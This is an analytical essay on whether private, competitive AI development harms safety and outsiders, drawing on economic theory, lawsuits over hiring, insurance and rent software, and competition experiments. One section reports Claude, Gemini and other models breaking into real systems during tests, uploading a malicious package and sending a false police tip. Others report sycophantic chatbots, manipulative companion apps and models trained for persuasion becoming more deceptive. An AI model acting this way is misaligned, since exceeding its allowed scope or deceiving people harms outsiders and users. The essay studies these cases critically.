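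The evidence from prisons that private ownership causes harm is weak. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. But the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are far too few to support a conclusion.

### Safety work that a contract cannot specify

Some AI safety work is easy to write into a contract or a regulation, which Hart and colleagues treat as a kind of contract. A government can require a developer to run specific tests, encrypt its model files or report accidents. It can't easily specify how long a researcher should spend on a strange result, how hard testers should try to break a model, or how worrying an ambiguous warning must be before the company delays a release. A developer can save weeks by doing these things badly, and an outsider would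 struggle to prove it had broken a rule. American prison standards have a similar weakness, because they often require a written policy without specifying what it should say.

By this test, private provision looks worst for safety work that is hard to specify and protects people other than the customer. The problem is probably more serious than in the prison model, where the government buys the service and cares about its quality. When a company sells a claims program to an insurer, for example, neither company has to care about the patients.

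But AI also has enormous scope for improvement, which favours private developers. A public laboratory whose staff gain little from good ideas may produce fewer of them, including new safety methods. The model therefore doesn't settle whether public or private development is better for AI as a whole. Hart and colleagues find health care similarly hard to judge, because both the gains from innovation and the damage from cost-cutting are large.

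The model predicts that publicly built AI would progress more slowly, with less pressure to skimp on testing. The director of a government laboratory would need permission to cancel a test and could not keep the money saved. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* explains the weaker incentives differently, arguing that public managers have softer budget limits because they lack control over the assets, not because they are easier to replace. A laboratory that expects more money when it overspends has less need to save on safety, but also less need to spend well.

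This protection depends on the official who gives permission. Hart and colleagues first assume that the official represents society's interests, then consider officials who take bribes or give jobs to political supporters. Robodebt required neither bribery nor patronage, because ministers wanted the savings and gave little weight to the people who would suffer from the cuts. A government that feared losing an AI race could approve shorter testing for much the same reason.

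A country can, however, make some functions public and leave others private. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They would keep the armed forces and nuclear weapons public. A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private owner to break a contract before it could act, which could be too late. By the same reasoning, companies could build advanced AI models while a public body decided whether to deploy the most dangerous ones. The companies would still do the testing during development, when much of the work that is hardest to specify in a contract is done.

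## Evidence on harm to people who did not buy the system

Systems built by private companies have also harmed people who never bought them, though the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others. Few of the best-known cases have reached a trial. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has decided only that the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true. A settlement ends a case without deciding what happened, and the companies that pay usually deny wrongdoing. The most reliable measurement of harm comes from researchers who were able to compare a company's scores with patients' health.

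### A health score that confused cost with need

American hospitals use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses who need extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that gave each patient a risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

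Hospitals and insurers paid for the program. The patients it passed over had no way to detect the fault, because they received no rejection letter and nobody could have seen the pattern from a single score.

The researchers reported the bias to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores under the old version and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

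The developer had little reason to resist, because a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients also gains from a score that finds them. This was therefore largely a failure of direct alignment. But some buyers also wanted to save money, and predicting cost made sense for that purpose.

### Rejected job applicants

Workday sells employers software that screens job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

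In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

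The decision doesn't settle whether the software discriminates. A hundred rejections don't either, since a qualified person can be unlucky or apply for very competitive jobs. A better test would compare how often similarly qualified people from different groups pass. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a group's pass rate is suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 30% of applicants under 40 passed and only 20% of older ones did, the ratio would be two-thirds, which is low enough to require an explanation.

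Applicants cannot calculate these rates, because only Workday and its customers have the data. Even a slight bias could affect many people. Workday told the court in 2025 that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. If bias caused one in a thousand of those rejections, it would have caused 1.1 million.

### Patients whose insurer stopped paying

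The dispute over nH Predict resembles the invented example of an insurer with a cheap claims tool, except that UnitedHealth's own subsidiary, naviHealth, built the software. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the software compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. He describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

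Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. The "90% error rate" often quoted online comes from the lawsuit and is based on these appeals. It may not apply to unchallenged denials, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. The table compares the allegation with figures Potter gives for all private Medicare plans, which mainly cover older Americans. The last row assumes that every overturned denial was wrong and every other denial was right.

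| | nH Predict, as alleged | All private Medicare plans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that patients appealed | 0.2% | 12% |
| Appeals that overturned the denial | 90% | More than 80% |
| Smallest possible share of wrongful denials | 0.2% | About 10% |

If the allegation is accurate, the true share of wrongful nH Predict denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. The 90% reversal rate on appeal is not far above the rate for private plans in general, so it is weak evidence about nH Predict itself. The low appeal rate may matter more, because an insurer that expects almost nobody to appeal has little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

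Denial rates offer some further evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, the care people need after leaving hospital, more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could reflect more wrongful denials or stricter reviews of unnecessary care. The pandemic also changed hospital care during those years, which may have affected the rate.

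UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has left that question for later. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, the program could have determined how long patients received care even though a doctor formally made each decision.

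Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims. The remaining claims concern the insurer's contract with its members, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose, the savings it expected and how it assessed its staff, but not the source code.

The case tests harm to outsiders less directly than Mobley's, because the patients were the insurer's customers, though they had not bought nH Predict. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance, since they would not have paid the same premiums if they had known how the insurer would handle claims.

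The dispute also shows that a court may take years to reach an answer. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027, four years after it began.

### Renters whose landlords shared software

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. The Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords, that some of its features limited rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information. If that is true, the higher rents that harmed renters were what made the software valuable to landlords, rather than a fault in it.

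*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that these algorithms cost renters in affected buildings an average of $70 a month, a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Those figures imply about 4.5 million affected homes.

The estimate comes from a model rather than a comparison of actual rents. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) calculates it as the difference between the rents landlords would charge if those using the same software maximised their combined profits and the rents they would charge if each acted alone. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to nearby buildings. If those buildings raise their rents too, fewer tenants leave, so a higher rent becomes profitable.

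In a textbook formula, the most profitable rent is the cost of providing the home multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1), where *e* is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising rent 1%. Suppose a home costs $1,200 a month to provide. A landlord acting alone might face an *e* of 5 and charge $1,500. If coordinating with other landlords reduced *e* to 4, the rent would be $1,600.

The Council therefore estimated what full coordination would cost renters, without showing that landlords had fully coordinated. RealPage complained that the Council never contacted it, Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reports. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), RealPage argues that its use of confidential data lowered rents and reduced vacancies because the rents in that data are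 typically lower than advertised ones. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) urged Portland to reject restrictions on pricing algorithms, saying that such tools can make competitive markets more efficient and that cities should build more housing. The Council agreed that a shortage of homes is the root cause of high housing costs.

RealPage agreed to change its software only after the government sued. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, it must stop using competitors' confidential information when it recommends rents. Any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. According to the Justice Department's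 *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the case was settled without a trial, a ruling on the facts or an admission by RealPage.

Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth $359,925,000 with 41 defendants, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms representing the renters. The settling companies deny wrongdoing. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* does not list RealPage among them.

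The settlement money covers seven years of leases but is less than a tenth of the Council's estimate for 2023 alone. Landlords kept most of what they gained if that estimate is roughly right, but if it is far too high, some may have paid mainly to avoid an expensive trial.

### Images of people who never agreed

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on the social network X, which earns money from advertisers and subscribers. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this, whether or not they used X.

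The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This is a count of images, not victims, and some of the adults may have consented.

X first responded by limiting image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Subscribers are fewer and easier to identify than other users, but a British government spokesman objected that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. In mid-January X said it would stop the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. The pressure had to come from others because the users who made the images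 had got what they asked for.

### Chatbots that please their users

A chatbot can also affect the people its users talk about. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

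The other person in the quarrel is an affected third party. The experiments measured what participants intended to do, not whether their friends and partners ended up worse off. Still, the results suggest that a company seeking repeat customers could profit from flattery that harms others.

Customers sometimes object to flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, after many users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much influence in training. Milder flattery is harder to notice, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred it.

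There is less evidence about how advertising in chatbots affects outsiders. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people using the persuasive chatbot chose unsponsored books half as often as people using ordinary search, so authors who had not paid for promotion would have lost half their sales. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so this loss would not have been ordinary competition from better books.

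Other studies concern harm to users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as attempts to make them feel guilty for leaving.

Most wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots also concern users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. These cases are about whether companies protect their own users, so they are more relevant to the claim that markets reward safety than to harm to outsiders.

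A lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams alleges harm to someone who was not using the chatbot. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

### Outside systems that AI models entered during tests

AI models have affected some outsiders while developers were still testing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real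 and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was filed as spam, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

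These break-ins are weak evidence that AI serves whoever pays for it, because no customer wanted them and no developer profited from them. But the developers' tests exposed outsiders to risks they had not accepted, and some of those outsiders might never have learned of the break-ins if the developers had not investigated. Public information about the damage comes largely from the companies responsible for it, and a developer that looked less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report.

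### Benefits to outsiders and missing base rates

AI products can also make outsiders safer. Pedestrians share the streets with Waymo's driverless taxis without paying for them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has strong reasons to protect people outside its cars, since crashes are visible, the operator is easy to identify, and victims can sue.

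Job applicants can also benefit from AI tools that employers buy to assess them. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied a recruitment company that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice chose the AI. The experiment tested interviews, not automated rejection, so it doesn't contradict Mobley's allegations.

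Both studies could calculate a rate, such as injuries per mile or offers per applicant. The lawsuits can't show what proportion of hiring programs discriminate or how many claims tools wrongly deny care. Scandals are also a biased sample, because journalists look for shocking stories and lawyers look for large groups of people with the same complaint and a defendant able to pay. Counting scandals could therefore make the typical system look worse than it is.

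The same selection also hides harm. The health score affected millions of patients, but outsiders learned of its bias only because researchers had access to a hospital's records. A program that wrongly rejects a few people at each of a thousand small firms may never be noticed by a reporter or a lawyer.

### Private and public systems

No published study appears to compare error rates in privately and publicly built AI systems that do the same job. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used methods similar to the one behind the biased health score, which suggests that developers of any kind can choose a bad stand-in measure.

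Medicare allows a partial comparison of private and public payers. In 2023 private plans made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval for care, almost two per member, according to Potter. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, made fewer than 400,000, or about one per hundred people. Private plans keep some of what they don't spend on care, so they have a reason to check more. But the gap is weak evidence about the accuracy of anyone's software, because traditional Medicare requires advance approval for only a few services. Private plans approved about 94% of requests, and some of the refusals will have prevented useless treatment.

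In January 2026 traditional Medicare began a trial of AI-assisted advance approval in six states. Private companies run the reviews and receive a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary spending. Comparing those states with others could show how such reviews affect patients in a public programme, but not whether software built by the government would treat patients better.

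## Evidence from other industries and experiments on competition and ethics

Lawsuits and scandals rarely show whether competition made a company behave badly, because nobody can see what the same company would have done with fewer rivals. Other industries offer better tests, since the number of competitors often varies by place or shifts when a government changes the rules.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory dislikes employing children and will accept a slightly lower income to avoid it. A rival hires children, who are cheaper, and cuts its prices. The owner has to match those prices, so profits fall, and a poorer owner will give up less income to act ethically, just as people spend less on most things when they are poorer. If profits were already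 near zero, the owner must hire children or shut down. Shleifer applies similar reasoning to bribery, executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercial ventures of universities.

The argument helps predict which misconduct will spread. A bribe that lets a firm avoid import duty lowers its costs, which puts pressure on its rivals to pay bribes too, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to report it. If an official instead demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has good reason to complain. Skipping a month of safety tests is more like the first kind of bribe, because it saves the developer money and the customer gets the product sooner.

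Shleifer doubts that shoppers will solve the problem, since most want cheap shoes and do not care who makes them. Appeals to conscience work better on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

### When the number of rivals makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that in many markets competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. Each firm in their model cares about both its profit and the harm it does, and chooses a price and an ethical standard, *a*. Raising the standard slightly costs the firm *c*′ per customer and makes the product worth *φ*′ less to each customer (*φ*′ is negative if customers prefer ethical products). It also does *W*′ of good per customer, which the firm values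 at *αW*′.

The firm can keep all its customers by cutting its price by *φ*′. Each customer then costs it *c*′ + *φ*′ and brings it *αW*′, so it keeps raising its standard until

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

Neither the number of customers nor the number of rivals appears in this equation. Competition gives a firm more reason to cut corners to win customers, but it also lowers the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel out.

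Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer partly about owners. Shleifer assumes that owners become less willing to pay for ethics as they get poorer, while Dewatripont and Tirole assume that owners value avoiding harm equally however much they earn. Their result also requires that prices can move freely and that the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to sales.

That last condition fits some AI safeguards but not others. Suppose it costs a developer $3 per customer to screen out dangerous requests, and its owners value the harm avoided at $4 per customer. They will pay for screening whether they have 1,000 customers or 500. But testing a model before release costs the same however many people use it. If the tests cost $3,000 and the owners again value the harm avoided at $4 per customer, testing is worthwhile with 1,000 customers ($4,000) but not with 500 ($2,000). The owners would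 therefore stop testing if a rival took half of their 1,000 customers.

In the model, when prices are fixed, more competition lowers standards if customers benefit when firms cut corners, and raises them if customers prefer ethical firms.

Competition can also lower standards when firms differ in how much they care about ethics. If it is intense enough, the least scrupulous firm sets the standard for the rest, because a more careful firm cannot match its offer without losing money. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues as evidence. Non-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them.

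Competition may spread some kinds of misconduct less easily than others. According to Thanassoulis's *Competition and Misconduct*, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Shortening a software test probably provokes very little emotional response.

### Tests that customers want to pass

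In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions, and the state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The garages' customers are drivers, who want their cars to pass whether or not they meet the standard, while other people breathe the fumes.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates after adjusting for location and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival led a station to pass roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

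Several details suggest that the stations were cheating, not that they happened to test cleaner cars:

- Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. They had no customers to lose, and having rivals nearby did not make them more lenient.
- Competition had a larger effect on cars for which cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the rules made this trick more likely to work on cars from before 2001.
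- New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.
- Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but garages still had an incentive to please drivers. Competition was probably not the main cause of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than one extra rival could explain. An AI developer that chose and paid its own safety evaluators would put them in a similar position to these garages, especially if several evaluators were competing for the work.

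Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to judge how likely the company is to default, and investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

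*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one step for between one in nine and one in five firms. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, firms with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with "investment grade" ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

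A third agency may have reduced the future profits that had made an honest reputation worth protecting, which would fit Klein and Leffler's theory. Alternatively, Fitch may have grown in industries where firms were becoming healthier or harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, and company accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch had a large market share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and higher ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition corrupted ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on emissions tests, where researchers could compare stations that could lose customers with stations that could not.

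### Hospitals that compete for patients

English hospitals also compete at fixed prices, but their customers want something different. In 2006 the National Health Service began letting patients choose where to have planned treatment. It paid hospitals a set price for each kind of treatment, so a hospital could attract more patients only by offering them something better.

Two groups of economists compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few, before and after the reform. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart attack deaths fell faster where there was more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found fewer deaths in more competitive areas, and hospitals there did not spend more.

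Critics objected that heart attack patients do not choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. The economists treat heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run overall, which is reasonable but leaves it unclear what the hospitals changed.

An earlier English reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, and prices were negotiable. These buyers could easily see prices and waiting times, but hospitals did not publish their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that waiting times fell where competition was stronger, while more heart attack patients died. Hospitals had apparently shortened waiting times in ways that worsened aspects of care buyers could not see.

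Hospitals in the 1990s had buyers who probably cared about patients but could not see how good the care was, so better information would have helped them. The drivers in New York could see their emissions test results, which made the problem worse because they wanted a false pass. Nothing a garage could tell these drivers would have protected the people breathing the fumes.

AI products can have either problem. A company that buys a coding assistant may never notice that it stores files insecurely, and competition could make security worse if providing it costs money. The insurer with the cheap claims tool is like the driver who wants a pass.

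### Airlines and common safety rules

Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet flying is very safe. The United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978 but kept its federal rules on maintenance, aircraft and pilots. Fatal accidents kept getting rarer over the following decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Then a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

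Common rules limit how much an airline can save by being careless, and a careful airline can count on its rivals having to pay for maintenance too. But airlines also have other reasons to be careful, because a crash kills their own customers and is widely reported, and investigators usually establish the cause. Aircraft and navigation also improved after 1978, so the falling accident rate is not a measure of how much the rules contributed.

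Financial pressure still seems to matter under those rules. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. This fits Shleifer's argument that firms spend less on good conduct when their income falls.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies heavily on the company it regulates. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after a flight-control system that many pilots knew nothing about repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. In 2020, congressional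 investigators blamed competitive pressure and weak oversight by the regulator, among other causes.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

In field studies, places with more competition may differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who competes, but the result can depend on how the researchers set up the competition and what they count as moral. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much results depend on these choices. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs at once, randomly assigning 18,123 people among them.

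In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each correct answer. Those in the competition group earned another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much people exaggerated their scores. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen, either with no reward or with a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

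Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). A randomly chosen person from the competition group would behave worse than one from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The differences between designs were much larger than the average effect. Only four of the 45 experiments produced strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one produced strong evidence that it made them behave better. The researchers estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. The result of a new experiment with 400 people could plausibly range from a moderate harm (−0.48) to a modest benefit (+0.31).

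Teams had also rated the quality of one another's designs. Huber and colleagues analysed the higher-rated half separately and found no clear evidence that competition harmed moral behaviour, although overall the ratings did not predict the results. All the participants were competing online against strangers for small sums, with no reputation, colleagues or regulator to worry about. The study is good evidence that competition has no large and uniform effect on individual morality, but much weaker evidence about companies.

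Part of the harm attributed to competition may come from people's belief that refusing is pointless. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues (2020) in which people could take €10 or save a mouse's life. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave up their €10. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model reason similarly. But in a market experiment by Bartling and colleagues (2015), more competition did not reduce concern for outsiders when sellers chose between a clean product and a cheaper one that harmed them.

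### A race between paired players

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which is closer to the race models. The researchers paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

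The player who got further won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a little in each round:

| Amount earned in the round | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

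Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their rival. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe choice in the same round multiplied the odds that the participant would choose unsafe development next by about 1.8 to 1.9.

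The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). But for participants who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival chose safe, the same estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe choices.

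The rules of the game may explain why people copied their rivals. The next table shows a player's average earnings against a rival, after allowing for setbacks, when neither player changes their choice between rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Player unsafe, rival safe | Player safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
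| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two plans earns more by matching the rival. A player who follows a rival into unsafe development could therefore be acting on a sensible calculation as well as a fear of falling behind.

Every participant had a rival and the prize never changed, so the experiment cannot show the effect of weaker or no competition. People might have taken many of the same risks alone if speed had been rewarded equally. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, whereas many of the harms that critics of AI worry about fall on outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. They also caution that these later analyses show associations and do not establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

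### Language models that learn to win an audience

Competition could also affect AI systems directly, if companies train them to win customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another language model each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

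The trained models became slightly more persuasive. With the second method, they won 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, depending on the model and task. El and Zou used a third language model to check 1,024 new messages of each kind for problems. The table shows the results for the second method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
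|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

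El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but most of these problems became more common. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78.

Some of the increases are very small in absolute terms. The paper's summary reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter.

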